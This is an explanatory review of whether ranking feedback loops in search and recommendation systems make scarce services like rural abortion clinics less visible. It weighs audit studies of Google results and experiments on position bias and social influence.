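# Feedback loops that lower the visibility of scarce resources in search and recommendation

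## What is the suspected loop, and where does the idea come from?

Search engines, map services and recommendation feeds depend on a ranking system, software that decides which results a person sees and in what order. Some of what people look for is scarce, such as a given kind of medical care in a rural county that may have one clinic for it, or none. Some researchers worry that ranking makes scarce services look a little scarcer with each cycle, because the software learns from what people use, and people mostly use what they can find.

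A study of abortion clinics contains a compact statement of this worry. Mejova, Gracyk and Robertson (2022), in *Googling for Abortion*, carried out an algorithm audit, meaning that they sent controlled queries to a system from outside (here Google, from 467 places in the United States) and recorded what came back. They looked at the location results, the short list of nearby places beside a map, and found fewer clinics there for poorer and rural areas. Late in the paper they suggest what might follow. Where access to abortion is already poor, a shortage of clinics in the results gives people the impression that there are none to go to. People then use the existing clinics less, and the clinics end up "down-ranked". The next person to search would presumably see even fewer of them, which closes the circle:

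few results → belief that nothing is available → little use → lower rank → few results

Mejova and colleagues offer this loop as an example in a passage on policy, but they did not test it. Their data are pages of search results and do not include searchers' beliefs or visits to clinics. They counted each business's reviews, which are one sign of use, but did not track whether places with few reviews fell in the results over time. They also call Google a black box and describe their remarks about its algorithm as speculation.

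### How a ranking system works

When someone in a small town searches for "abortion clinic near me", the ranking system first gathers candidates, the listings that might fit the query, each the entry for one service, business or page. It then scores each candidate on how useful it is likely to be to this person. The score can depend on distance, the words on the clinic's website, its business category and its reviews. The system displays the highest-scoring candidates in order. Google's location results showed at most three places when Mejova and colleagues studied them, so a clinic with the fourth-highest score did not appear there.

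A listing's exposure is how often and how prominently it is shown to people. Engagement is what the company records of their response, such as clicks, calls, visits and reviews. Many ranking systems use these records to update listings' scores, on the assumption that a listing people choose is a good one. But a listing needs exposure before it can collect any engagement. A clinic may have few clicks because it is a poor match for what people want or because hardly anyone saw it, and you can't tell which from the number of clicks alone.

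### Four claims, each of which can fail

Each of the four arrows in the circle is a separate factual claim, and if any one of them is false, there is no loop.

- **Few results make people believe that nothing is available.** They may not. The map is only part of the page, and Mejova and colleagues point out that people can also phone a hospital or ask a friend. They cite a small survey in which 45% of women who had an abortion in Nebraska had found their clinic through an online search, which leaves more than half who found it some other way.
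- **The belief leads to less use.** Someone who thinks there is no clinic nearby may search again under the name of a larger city and travel there. She may even end up at the clinic that the first search left out.
- **Less use leads to a lower rank.** For this the software has to count engagement, and count it in a way that hurts the clinic. Rank is also relative. If every listing in a thinly populated county gets few clicks, low use by itself changes nothing about the order. The clinic drops only if something else gains on it, for instance a crisis pregnancy center, an organization that counsels against abortion and does not provide it.
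- **A lower rank leads to fewer results.** A clinic that slips from first place to second is still on the map. With three places to fill, the slip that removes it is the one from third to fourth, and in an area with hardly any competing listings that may never happen.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, break down a related loop into its parts in the same way. The loop concerns social media and politics, and connects what a platform shows people, what they think, and what they engage with. They conclude that each connection probably exists in some form, with effects that are often small and depend on the setting. They do not conclude that the whole loop exists, because the studies of the separate parts measured different things and do not fit together. They also observe that the algorithm controls only the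 step from engagement to what people see next. The other steps depend on psychology and circumstance, which are harder for a platform to change.

The clinic version of the loop differs from the social media version in a way that matters for testing it. A social media user comes back every day, so one person's behavior can affect what that same person sees later. Few people look for an abortion clinic more than once or twice, so if the loop exists, it has to work across strangers, with one searcher's decision to give up making clinics less visible to the next.

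### O'Neil's self-perpetuating models

Mejova and colleagues borrowed the underlying idea from Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who worked as a data scientist before writing about the harm that statistical models can do. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil (2016) describes a class of models that "define their own reality and use it to justify their results". She calls these models self-perpetuating, meaning that their output helps to create the evidence that then seems to confirm them.

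Her first case is a teacher-rating scheme that Michelle Rhee, the schools chancellor in Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009. At the end of the 2010–11 school year, the district dismissed 206 teachers with low ratings. One was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher well regarded by her principal and her pupils' parents. Half of her rating came from a "value-added" score, a statistical estimate of how much of the change in her pupils' test results was due to her. Wysocki suspected that their earlier results were inflated. Many of her pupils came from a school where reporters had found an unusual number of erasures on the answer sheets, a sign that somebody might have corrected the tests. If the earlier results were too high, an honest result a year later would look like a decline and count against her. Education Week (2012) described the same risk at the time. A district official conceded that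 the erasures were "suggestive" but maintained that the district had treated her fairly.

O'Neil's complaint is that the district got no feedback after the dismissals. It removed the teachers with low scores, and their removal then looked like proof that the score worked. Because those teachers no longer taught in the district, nobody there could discover a mistake. Wysocki found a job within days at a school in an affluent part of northern Virginia. However well she taught there, her work could not correct the score that had led to her dismissal.

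The value-added formula probably did not decide most of the 206 dismissals, though O'Neil writes as though it had decided them all. Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in ‘Value Added’ Scores*, reported that in 2012–13 test scores weighed heavily in the ratings of only 440 of the district's roughly 4,000 teachers. People also checked some of the formula's results. The same article reports that the district's contractor had miscalculated 44 scores, one of which had led to a firing that officials were trying to reverse. Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS*, found that when low-rated teachers left under the scheme, pupils' achievement rose by 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.21 in math (a standard deviation measures how widely results are spread).

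That is an average across many classrooms, and it does not show that Wysocki's score was right. But it does show that a self-perpetuating model can be right. Such a model is self-perpetuating because the people who rely on it would see the same apparent success whether it was right or wrong. Testing it requires evidence that the model did not shape, which Adnot and colleagues tried to collect.

The idea needs care when applied to search, because O'Neil uses Google and Amazon as good examples of companies that correct their errors using feedback. She writes that if Amazon began recommending lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks would collapse and the company would adjust the algorithm. She praises baseball statistics for a similar reason, since new games are played almost daily for half the year and analysts can compare the results with their predictions. The teacher score had no such feedback,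 whereas a search engine has more than anyone could read.

However, this feedback covers only the items that people are shown. The software records that the teenager ignored the lawn-care book, but clicks can't reveal that a clinic was left out, because nobody can click on or ignore something that never appeared. O'Neil's example of credit scores is closer to this problem than the one about teachers. Some employers turn away applicants with bad credit, joblessness then makes their credit worse, and the employers never learn how many good workers they passed over. She later applied the idea directly to a ranking system. In PBS's *Facebook's Algorithm vs. Democracy*, a commentary from after the 2016 election, she describes Facebook's feed as a loop in which people share engaging posts more and the algorithm then finds more posts like them.

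O'Neil gives three marks of a harmful model: opacity, scale and damage. Google Search clearly has the first two. Outsiders cannot inspect how it ranks clinics, and Mejova and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.4 million searches for abortion clinics in 2015 alone. Damage is much less clear, because most of the location results in their audit were real abortion clinics, and the closest one was usually among them. Someone would still have to establish whether the remaining gaps keep people from care and whether those gaps reinforce themselves. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O’Neil* (2026), she shifted the emphasis slightly, to secrecy, the absence of anyone responsible for checking the system, and people having no choice but to use it. The last of these fits a search engine less well than a teacher rating, since people have other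 ways to find a clinic.

### Reinforcing and dampening loops

A feedback loop can be reinforcing or dampening. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes further change in the same direction. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* (Trilling, 2024) gives the example of a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the speaker's sound, the speaker plays it back louder, and the noise builds. The paper's example of a dampening loop, which counteracts a change, is a thermostat that turns the heating down once the room is warm enough.

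The suspected loop in search is reinforcing because low exposure would lead to even lower exposure. The same mechanism can also increase a listing's visibility. Trilling describes how platforms may rank widely shared posts higher, which puts them in front of more people, some of whom share them again.

Reinforcing and dampening effects can operate at once. Suppose a searcher finds no clinic near her town, tries the nearest big city and clicks on a clinic there. If the software credits that click to searches from her town, the distant clinic's score goes up, and the next person may see it straight away. This dampening effect would start from the same shortage of results that is supposed to start the reinforcing one. Trilling argues that loops in digital media often contain such counterforces, and that even reinforcing effects tend to level off. The loop could therefore exist but stop well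 short of making a clinic disappear from the results.

### Mirroring, exaggerating and compounding scarcity

A search from a rural area can return few clinics for different reasons, and people who write about unequal search results do not always distinguish between them. Suppose a rural area has one fifth as many clinics within reach as a city has, and that no clinic opens or closes. The table uses invented numbers to show how many clinics a rural search returns, as a fraction of what a city search returns.

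| | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results mirror the scarcity | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Results exaggerate it once | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Results exaggerate it more each round | 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/40 |

Only the bottom row of the table describes the loop. When results mirror scarcity, they are accurate, and the remedy is more clinics. Results that exaggerate scarcity by a constant amount do harm, perhaps a lot, but the harm does not grow, and a single correction would end it. In the loop, a correction to the results may not last if the software continues to treat low use as a sign of low quality. The decline can be less steep than in the table, and it can eventually stop, but it has to come from engagement. A gap that widens because Google changed its software or because a clinic closed is not an example of the loop.

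An audit covering only the first month could not distinguish the middle row from the bottom one. Most of what Mejova and colleagues report fits mirroring. States with more clinics got more clinic results, and the researchers write that the results "reflect existing inequalities". Their most striking case, Joplin, Missouri, goes beyond mirroring. It was the only place in the study whose searches never returned an abortion clinic, although there was one about 70 miles away in Fayetteville, Arkansas. They mention Joplin immediately after describing the loop, so readers could easily take the town for an example of it.

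The researchers suggest that Google may limit how far away a place can be and still appear on the map. A simple mileage limit cannot fully explain the Fayetteville clinic's absence, because the average clinic in their results was 73 miles from the searcher. Crisis pregnancy centers and general clinics closer to Joplin may have taken the available spots. Under either explanation, the clinic would be missing every week regardless of what anyone clicked, which puts Joplin in the middle row. Low engagement may also have contributed, but nothing in the audit points to it.

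Compounding could also be hard to detect afterward. A clinic that loses enough patients may close. The search results would then match the real supply again, so an audit after the closure would show that the search engine reflects scarcity accurately.

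## Do searches from underserved areas return fewer useful results?

The suspected loop can start only if searches from underserved areas, places with few providers of a service relative to need, return fewer useful results than searches from elsewhere. The most detailed evidence comes from the abortion clinic audit by Mejova and colleagues, who tried to imitate a woman who has already decided to have an abortion and wants to find a clinic.

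The researchers collected 20 queries, mostly from Google's own search suggestions, and dropped those that never produced a map. The remaining ten included "abortion clinic near me", "free abortion" and "pregnancy termination". The 467 locations covered every state and included large and small cities, and rich and poor, rural and urban, and Republican and Democratic counties. Every Monday for 14 weeks, from October 2019 to January 2020, a program sent each query to Google as if from each location, without logging in. The researchers then used lists of known clinics and centers and the businesses' websites to sort the businesses on the maps into abortion clinics, crisis pregnancy centers, other medical clinics and everything else. They did not phone or visit any of the businesses.

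### What the maps showed

About 70% of the pages included location results. Abortion clinics made up 79.4% of these results, crisis pregnancy centers 6.9%, and medical clinics that did not provide abortions 9.2%. The rest included dentists, churches and prisons. The researchers cite an earlier audit of 68 large cities that found 21.7% crisis pregnancy centers, so Google had apparently improved.

The wording of a query made a large difference wherever the searcher lived. "Abortion clinic" produced location results, which show clinics on a map, 89.2% of the time, but when the program added the name of the place, the figure fell to 45.1%.

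To find out what the maps left out, Mejova and colleagues compared them with a confidential list of clinics from Advancing New Standards in Reproductive Health, a research group at the University of California, San Francisco. When a map showed at least one clinic, the nearest one shown was within five miles of the nearest clinic on the list in 86.9% of cases. The difference was more than 50 miles in only 2.5% of cases.

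This measure slightly favors Google because it pools all ten queries from a given Monday, though few people would type all ten, and skips the weeks in which a location got no clinic at all. Still, when the researchers pooled all 14 weeks, they found only 26 locations where the list contained a noticeably closer clinic than any Google had shown. At 18 others, Google had shown a closer clinic than any on the list.

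The list may also omit some clinics. Cartwright, Karunaratne and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying National Availability of Abortion Care and Distance From Major US Cities*, built the original version by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo. A clinic that ranks very low in search results could be missing from both the list and the maps for that reason, and comparing the two would not reveal it. There are probably few such clinics, because the list's state totals agree almost perfectly with a count by the Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that also surveyed doctors and used health department records.

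Crisis pregnancy centers rarely appeared on the maps, but those that did tended to be close to the searcher, at a median distance of 8 miles, compared with 37 miles for clinics. When both appeared for the same query, a center was the nearest result 75.9% of the time. This mostly reflects how many centers there are. Swartzendruber, Luisi and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Analyses of Crisis Pregnancy Centers and Abortion Facilities*, counted 2,546 centers and 757 clinics in 2021. They also found that 26.6% of small census areas were within 15 miles of a center but not within 15 miles of a clinic. In those areas, even a perfectly accurate map would show a center as the nearest result unless the ranking system left centers out.

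### Joplin, Missouri

Searches from Joplin, in southwestern Missouri, never returned the clinic 70 miles away in Fayetteville, Arkansas. A third of the location results were crisis pregnancy centers, and the rest were general clinics.

Clinics were scarcer around Joplin than almost anywhere else in the country. Cartwright and colleagues found one clinic in Missouri in 2017 and three in Arkansas. For people in Springfield, the largest city in that part of Missouri, the closest clinic was also the one in Fayetteville, 136 miles away by road. However, Swartzendruber and colleagues counted 73 crisis pregnancy centers in Missouri in 2021, which fits the explanation that closer businesses took the places on Joplin's map.

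Low engagement could have kept the Fayetteville clinic off that map only if Google tracked engagement separately for each searcher's location. The clinic has one listing with one set of reviews, written by patients from all over the region. If the software uses only that overall record, a lack of interest from Joplin hardly affects it.

### Poorer and more rural places

Joplin is a single case. For the whole country, Mejova and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same. The outcome was the number of clinic results a location got across the ten queries on a given Monday, up to a maximum of 30 because each map showed three places. Dividing the total clinic results by the number of locations and weeks gives an average of about 14. The average for crisis pregnancy centers, which the researchers modeled separately,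 was about 1.2.

| | Change in clinic results | Change in crisis pregnancy center results |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clinics in the state (logarithm) | +2.406 | −0.296 |
| Median household income | +1.471 | −0.203 |
| Rural share of the population | −0.411 | −0.491 |
| Republican share of the 2016 vote | −0.232 | +0.168 |

The last three rows give the change for a county one standard deviation above the average. A county this much richer got about 1.5 more clinic results, roughly a tenth of the average, and one this much more rural got 0.4 fewer, or about 3%. The number of clinics in the state mattered more. A state with twice as many clinics got about 1.7 more results per location, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms.

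Searches from poorer and more rural places returned fewer clinics, though the rural difference was small. These numbers don't show whether Google exaggerated the scarcity or only mirrored it, because the regression accounts for how many clinics a state has but not how many are near the searcher. For example, it treats Lubbock and Fort Worth, Texas, as equally well supplied. Cartwright and colleagues counted 21 clinics in Texas in 2017 and found that people in Lubbock had to travel 308 miles to reach the closest one, in Fort Worth.

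Rural share and income may therefore stand in for the missing information about local supply. Within a single state, most kinds of health care are scarcer in rural areas. In the Florida Panhandle, rural areas have 1.50 health facilities per 1,000 residents and other areas have 3.75, according to *Measuring Healthcare Accessibility and Resilience for Smart and Connected Rural Communities* (2026). If abortion clinics follow the same pattern, even an accurate map would show fewer of them to rural searchers, and the regression coefficient for rural share would be negative. Income could also reflect local supply, since many of the richest counties are suburbs of big cities, where clinics are concentrated.

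Mejova and colleagues could have checked whether the maps reflected local scarcity or exaggerated it. They had calculated the distance from every search location to the nearest known clinic, but they did not include it in the regression. If including it had reduced the coefficients for income and rural share to almost zero, the maps would have been reflecting local scarcity. Any remaining difference would have suggested exaggeration. The researchers also do not report whether the 26 locations where Google missed a closer clinic were unusually poor or rural, which would help answer the question.

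The estimates for state laws are another reason for caution. A requirement that doctors have admitting privileges at a hospital was associated with 1.351 fewer clinic results, which makes sense if the rule forces clinics to close. But rules about the size of procedure rooms were associated with 0.944 more. It is hard to see how such rules could increase the number of clinic results, so the association probably reflects other differences between states.

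The second column of the table shows that rural searchers also saw fewer crisis pregnancy centers, so centers did not simply replace clinics on rural maps. The drop of 0.491 is about 40% of the average for centers. The models use the same characteristics, so the numbers in a row can be added. A county one standard deviation more rural than average got about 0.9 fewer results for clinics and centers combined. More than half of that shortfall was crisis pregnancy centers, which a woman looking for a clinic does not need.

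This suggests that rural searches returned fewer location results of any kind, perhaps because Google had fewer businesses to choose from or showed a map less often. But neither model includes general clinics, which may have filled some of the gaps, as they did in Joplin. If rural searches did return fewer locations overall, that would have little to do with engagement with abortion clinics in particular.

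### Advertisements

Advertisements often appear above the location results. In *Google Search Advertising after Dobbs v. Jackson*, Mejova, Robertson and colleagues (2025) studied these ads during the year after the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in June 2022. They ran 20 queries every day from all 435 congressional districts and collected more than 3.6 million ads. Crisis pregnancy centers placed 46.8% of the ads and abortion clinics placed 29.9%. Most of the rest came from groups campaigning for abortion rights.

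Centers were far more prominent in the ads than on the maps. Part of the difference comes from the queries, because the 2025 study included general questions such as "is abortion dangerous", which attracted the most ads from centers. For searches like "abortion clinic", which are closer to those in the map audit, centers' share of the ads was still between 19% and 40%.

Differences in ads between areas are poor evidence of a feedback loop in ranking, because they mainly reflect who is spending money and where. Businesses do not pay for their place in the ordinary location results, whereas advertisers choose search terms and areas and bid for the space. Predicted clicks also count in Google's ad auction, so low engagement can make an ad more expensive, but an organization with enough money can pay the higher price and stay visible. A crisis pregnancy center with generous donors, for example,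 can stay at the top of the page whether or not people want what it offers.

Advertisers may even counteract the effect of scarcity on search results. States with a total ban on abortion had a higher proportion of clinic ads than states that allowed it only in the first trimester. Arkansas was among the states with the largest share of ads from clinics and abortion-rights groups, while Minnesota, where abortion remained legal, had the smallest. Mejova and colleagues suggest that these groups may have concentrated on restrictive states to tell people about services across the border. If so, advertisers responded to scarcity by supplying information about clinics elsewhere, which would dampen the feedback loop. The researchers saw no obvious link with region, population density or political conservatism, though they did not test this formally.

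The researchers tested whether changes in state law altered the ads by comparing states that changed their law with a weighted mix of states that did not. The share of ads in favor of abortion rights fell by an estimated 1 percentage point in Idaho and West Virginia, which introduced bans during the year, and by 6 points in South Carolina and Ohio, which relaxed their bans. Neither change was statistically significant, so the researchers could not attribute any shift to the laws. But with only four states, they could easily have missed a real effect. The margin of error for South Carolina and Ohio runs from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about 21.

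### Local news and election offices

Abortion is an unusual search topic because it involves bitter political conflict and organizations that try to attract each other's clients. A study of news searches offers a comparison, since many American communities have also lost their local newspapers.

*How Google is hurting local news* (Lelkes, Fischer and Jaidka, 2020) summarizes the researchers' journal article, *Auditing Local News Presence on Google News*. They searched Google News for 32 topics, once for each of the 3,141 counties in the United States. Some topics were local, such as "mayor" and "school board", and others were general, such as "president". The roughly 96,000 searches returned more than 12 million results, which the researchers classified as coming from local or national outlets.

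Searches for local topics returned more local outlets, but national outlets tended to rank higher. When the researchers separately searched for "early voting" a week before the 2020 election, only 20% of the first ten results were local. *Google News Prioritizes National Media over Local*, the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the audit, describes national outlets as having priority even when people search for local subjects.

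The number of local outlets in a county made no difference to how many local outlets appeared in the results. Someone in a rural county without a newspaper was as likely to see a local outlet as someone in a large metropolitan area, presumably because Google filled the space with local outlets from elsewhere. A newspaper from three counties away may not have been much use to people with no local news, however. The clinic results, by contrast, followed supply closely.

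The outlets that did best had more money and larger readerships. This could be due to popularity bias, the tendency of a ranking system to favor what people have already used a lot, which is one of the steps the feedback loop requires. A simpler possible explanation, from Magnusson (2021) in *Local News in Google News*, is that a large newsroom publishes more articles on more subjects and so has more chances to appear.

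Magnusson, an economist at Google writing in a personal capacity, disagreed with much of the audit. Among other things, he objected to how it measured inequality. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all outlets appear equally often and close to 1 if one outlet gets nearly all the appearances. The original researchers calculated it for the whole country at once and got 0.825, so a Sacramento newspaper's absence from a search for the weather in Boston counted as inequality. Magnusson recalculated it county by county from the same data and got an average of 0.69. For local topics taken one at a time, the average fell from 0.668 to 0.289.

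He also pointed out that, in the audit's own charts, local outlets supplied at least three quarters of the first five results for half of the local topics. Weather was the only local topic where their share was below half.

I think Magnusson is right about the geography, and his reading of the charts weakens the claim that national outlets crowd out local ones in searches on local subjects. But his correction is flawed as a way to study scarcity because it counts, in each county, only the outlets that appeared in at least one search there. Leaving out newspapers that Google never showed makes the results look more equal. He acknowledges this in a footnote and replies that the original calculation has the same problem. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the audit, later printed Magnusson's critique (2022) and a reply by Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes (2022).

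Election offices make a useful contrast because they are not scarce; every US county has officials who run its elections. In *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results*, Perreault, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran 161 election queries from 786 locations in the weeks around the 2022 midterms. They checked whether the state, county and local government websites in the results served the place the search came from. The websites did not in 71% of cases, and the figure for county websites was 92%. When the elections website of Brevard County, Florida, appeared, the search came from another state 94% of the time.

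The errors were less harmful than you would expect from these percentages, because correct websites typically ranked third and incorrect ones seventh. On pages with both, a correct one came first 84% of the time. But a fifth of all pages had only incorrect ones. Perreault and colleagues do not report whether small or rural places fared worse, so their study can't settle whether the problem is worse in underserved areas. It does show that a local service can be missing from the results even where it exists, and that a few websites can appear in results far outside the area they serve. Ten websites accounted for 36% of all state, county and local government results.

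Newer forms of search may have similar gaps. In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) examined AI-written summaries for 1,920 health queries in 12 countries. They found that the summaries used fewer domestic sources in smaller countries, for which the services were less localized.

### Did the gaps grow?

The evidence above concerns how unequal the results are, while a feedback loop would change them over time. Mejova and colleagues repeated their clinic searches 14 times, so their data can show at least short-term changes. If there had been a runaway feedback loop during those weeks, places with few clinics should have fallen further behind.

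Searches from underserved areas caught up a little. The mix of results was fairly steady through October 2019, but between October 28 and November 11 the proportion of abortion clinics rose by about 5%. In states with few clinics per person, a location gained an average of 1.27 clinic results and lost 0.37 crisis pregnancy center results. In states with more clinics, a location gained an average of 0.73 clinic results, and the number of crisis pregnancy center results hardly changed.

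The researchers suspect that the change came from BERT, a language model that Google announced on October 25 as part of its search engine to help interpret queries. They cannot be sure, because many businesses, including 188 abortion clinics, also changed their category on Google that autumn, mostly in October. If BERT was responsible, part of the earlier shortage came from Google misinterpreting queries or listings, not from people neglecting the clinics. Searches from Joplin still returned no clinics after the change.

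A slow feedback loop could have continued despite this improvement. An update that raises clinics in search results everywhere might hide a gradual decline in a few rural counties, and the researchers did not publish separate trends for such places. Fourteen weeks may also be too short to detect a loop. If only a handful of people in a county search for an abortion clinic each month, the software would need a long time to learn anything from their clicks.

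Abortion clinics also had more reviews than their competitors, with a median of 22 against 9 for crisis pregnancy centers and 8 for general clinics. One would expect them to have fewer if low engagement were reducing their visibility. They usually appeared first or second on the map, with crisis pregnancy centers lower down. Abortion clinics did have worse ratings, with a median of 3.7 out of 5 against 4.3 for the centers, so a ranking system that relied mostly on ratings could still put them at a disadvantage, but that would be a different mechanism from low use. Mejova and colleagues also mention that opponents of abortion or automated accounts, rather than patients, could have posted some of the reviews.

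These medians also leave out businesses that did not appear in the results. The audit found 553 different abortion clinics, while the fullest count at the time was about 800. Many of the missing clinics were probably in big cities, where dozens compete for three places. But a rural clinic that had already lost its place for lack of engagement would be missing too, so its low number of reviews would not lower the median.

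The year of advertising data shows no steady drift either. On an average day, crisis pregnancy centers and anti-abortion groups had about half of the ads, and their share usually stayed within about five percentage points of its average. But advertisers can pay to regain lost visibility, so a stable share of ads is weak evidence about the maps.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), which used the same software as the clinic audit to collect results, includes the standard caveat that its data represent only what someone might have seen at the time of collection. One round of searches can show that results are unequal. To show that low use one year caused low rank the next, researchers would have to repeat the searches in the same places over a longer period and have some record of how people used the clinics in between.

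A first comparison with the 2019 maps may already be possible, because the result pages that Mejova and her co-authors collected in 2022 and 2023 presumably contained maps as well as ads. The comparison would be hard to interpret because many clinics closed after the Supreme Court's decision, which alone would have changed the maps.

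## Do people use less of what they are shown less?

If the maps leave out clinics in some places, the loop continues only if people then use those clinics less. Researchers have good evidence for a narrow version of this step: people choose an item less often when it appears lower on a page. This is partly because of position bias, the tendency to notice and click higher results more, whatever their quality. Researchers know much less about what people do when the list is nearly empty.

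Researchers cannot measure position bias from ordinary click records. The top result on a page usually gets the most clicks, but the ranking system put it there based on a prediction that people would want it. Its extra clicks could come from its position, its quality or both. To separate the two effects, researchers need the order to change for a reason unrelated to quality.

### Shuffled hotels and swapped search results

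Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analyzed 166,036 hotel searches made on the travel site Expedia in late 2012 and early 2013. In about a third of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order as an experiment, so good and bad hotels were equally likely to appear at the top.

People still clicked hotels higher in the list much more often. On average, a hotel in the random lists had about a 4.4% chance of being clicked. After adjusting for price, star rating and other features, Ursu found that hotels in the first five places were 6.2 percentage points more likely to be clicked than hotels in 21st place or lower. For places six to ten, the advantage was 2.7 points. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its place made no difference to whether they booked it. A low place therefore reduces a hotel's bookings because fewer people look at it.

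Under Expedia's usual order, hotels ranked higher also got more bookings per click, probably because Expedia put suitable hotels first. A researcher without the random lists could easily have mistaken this difference for an effect of rank.

Ursu also estimated, in dollars, the effort of looking one place further down the list. In the version published in 2018, *The Power of Rankings* puts it at $1.92 on average, whereas earlier estimates without random ordering were as high as $35. The average hotel in the data cost $160 a night. A very small inconvenience can therefore shift many clicks, at least when the page offers two dozen other hotels.

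The literature discussed here includes no comparable experiment by Google on its own results, but Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran one from outside the company in *An engine not a camera*. Their browser extension rearranged search pages just before they appeared. For each search it picked an arrangement at random, such as the normal page or one with the first two results swapped. Eighty-five people used it for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024, which produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

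Google's top result received 43% of the clicks in first place, 24% when the extension moved it to second, and about 16% in third. Whichever result was first got the most clicks, even if Google had ranked it third. If a ranking system learned only from raw clicks, almost any order it tried would therefore appear correct, which is very close to what O'Neil means by a self-perpetuating model. Quality still had some effect, because Google's top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

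The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the sample is not representative. For privacy, the extension did not store what people searched for, so nobody can check whether people looking for a doctor behave differently from people looking for a recipe. The effect may be weaker for scarce services, because position mattered more on searches for which Google reported many matching pages. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the results of such searches are closer in quality, so people's choices depend more on the order. They did not vary the number of matches, so this is only a correlation.

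On the other hand, a low-ranked result can lose even more clicks because of what surrounds it. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and also had to compete with ads and the box. An earlier experiment, described in *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011), shuffled the top four results of a search engine for a week. The second-best result got far fewer clicks in second place when the best one was directly above it than it got there on average. A clinic listed below a crisis pregnancy center could lose more or fewer visitors than these averages suggest, depending on how many searchers find the center appealing.

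The loss of engagement from falling from first to second place varies by platform and type of content. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) compared posts in Reddit's politics section that had almost identical scores but that the software still had to put in some order. Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6% more comments. A study of search ads, summarized in *Performative Power* (2022), found that the same move increased clicks by about 21%. A fall from first to second place therefore loses a post 30% of its comments and an ad 17% of its clicks, compared with 44% of clicks for an ordinary Google result.

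Thumbtack, a website where people look for plumbers, house cleaners and other local professionals, is closer to the case of clinics. In most of a sample containing half of its searches, the company swapped two professionals on the list, usually adjacent ones. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*, reports a large advantage for higher positions, although it was much smaller than the company had estimated from its ordinary records. To be counted, a customer had to choose a professional, answer questions about the job and send a message, which takes more effort than a click.

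The proportion of Thumbtack visitors who contacted at least one professional was only 0.47% lower in the half with swaps, a difference that could be due to chance. The swaps changed which professionals got the work but had little effect on whether visitors found one. This suggests that small ranking errors do little harm to searchers who have plenty of alternatives, but a rural searcher whose map omits the only clinic has no other clinic to contact.

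We can learn even less about her from the experiments on Expedia and Google. Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and the browser extension sent the researchers a record only when someone clicked, so both datasets leave out people who looked at the page and gave up. The experiments also moved items up and down a page without removing them, while the suspected loop ends with a clinic disappearing from the map. Newer work has not closed this gap. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an extension that reorders posts on X, but the outcome studied was political feeling.

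### Popularity that feeds on itself

Experiments that randomize what each person sees usually assume that what one person is shown does not affect anyone else. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) points out that this assumption can fail on real platforms, where people in the comparison group respond to choices made by people in the treated group. The suspected loop consists of such effects between strangers. To observe them, an experimenter needs several separate populations, each with its own history.

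Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created such populations on a website called Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the researchers divided this group at random into eight "worlds" that developed independently. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

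The download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. The most successful songs differed from world to world, so quality alone did not decide success. In the first version of the experiment, each person saw the songs in a random arrangement. The second version listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and success became both more unequal and less predictable.

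The researchers measured a song's quality by its success among people who could not see the counts. By that standard, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Even the best songs did not reliably get the same share of downloads, and their shares varied the most.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed the Music Lab data and found that other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Ursu found the same division between looking and buying at Expedia. According to MIT News, the reanalysis also suggests that the order of the songs may have contributed as much to the unpredictability as the download counts. If so, Music Lab is better evidence about ranking than it first appears,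 and more relevant to people looking at a map of clinics, who may not know or care how many others clicked.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), two of the original researchers, Salganik and Watts, inverted the popularity figures so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, then let another 12,207 people use the site. For most songs the false popularity gradually became real, though the very best songs eventually recovered. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall, which is more directly relevant to scarce services than the change in which songs were popular. It suggests that a bad ranking can reduce total use as well as redirect it, perhaps because people who tried the songs at the top were disappointed and left.

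A good clinic may not recover as the best songs did, because all 48 songs stayed on the site throughout, and anyone willing to scroll could find the one at the bottom. A clinic ranked fourth on a map that shows only three places does not have this chance. Fashion should also matter less for clinics than for songs. Teenagers had no particular need for any of the songs, and a hit in one world could easily have been a flop in another, whereas someone who needs an abortion will not settle for whatever is popular.

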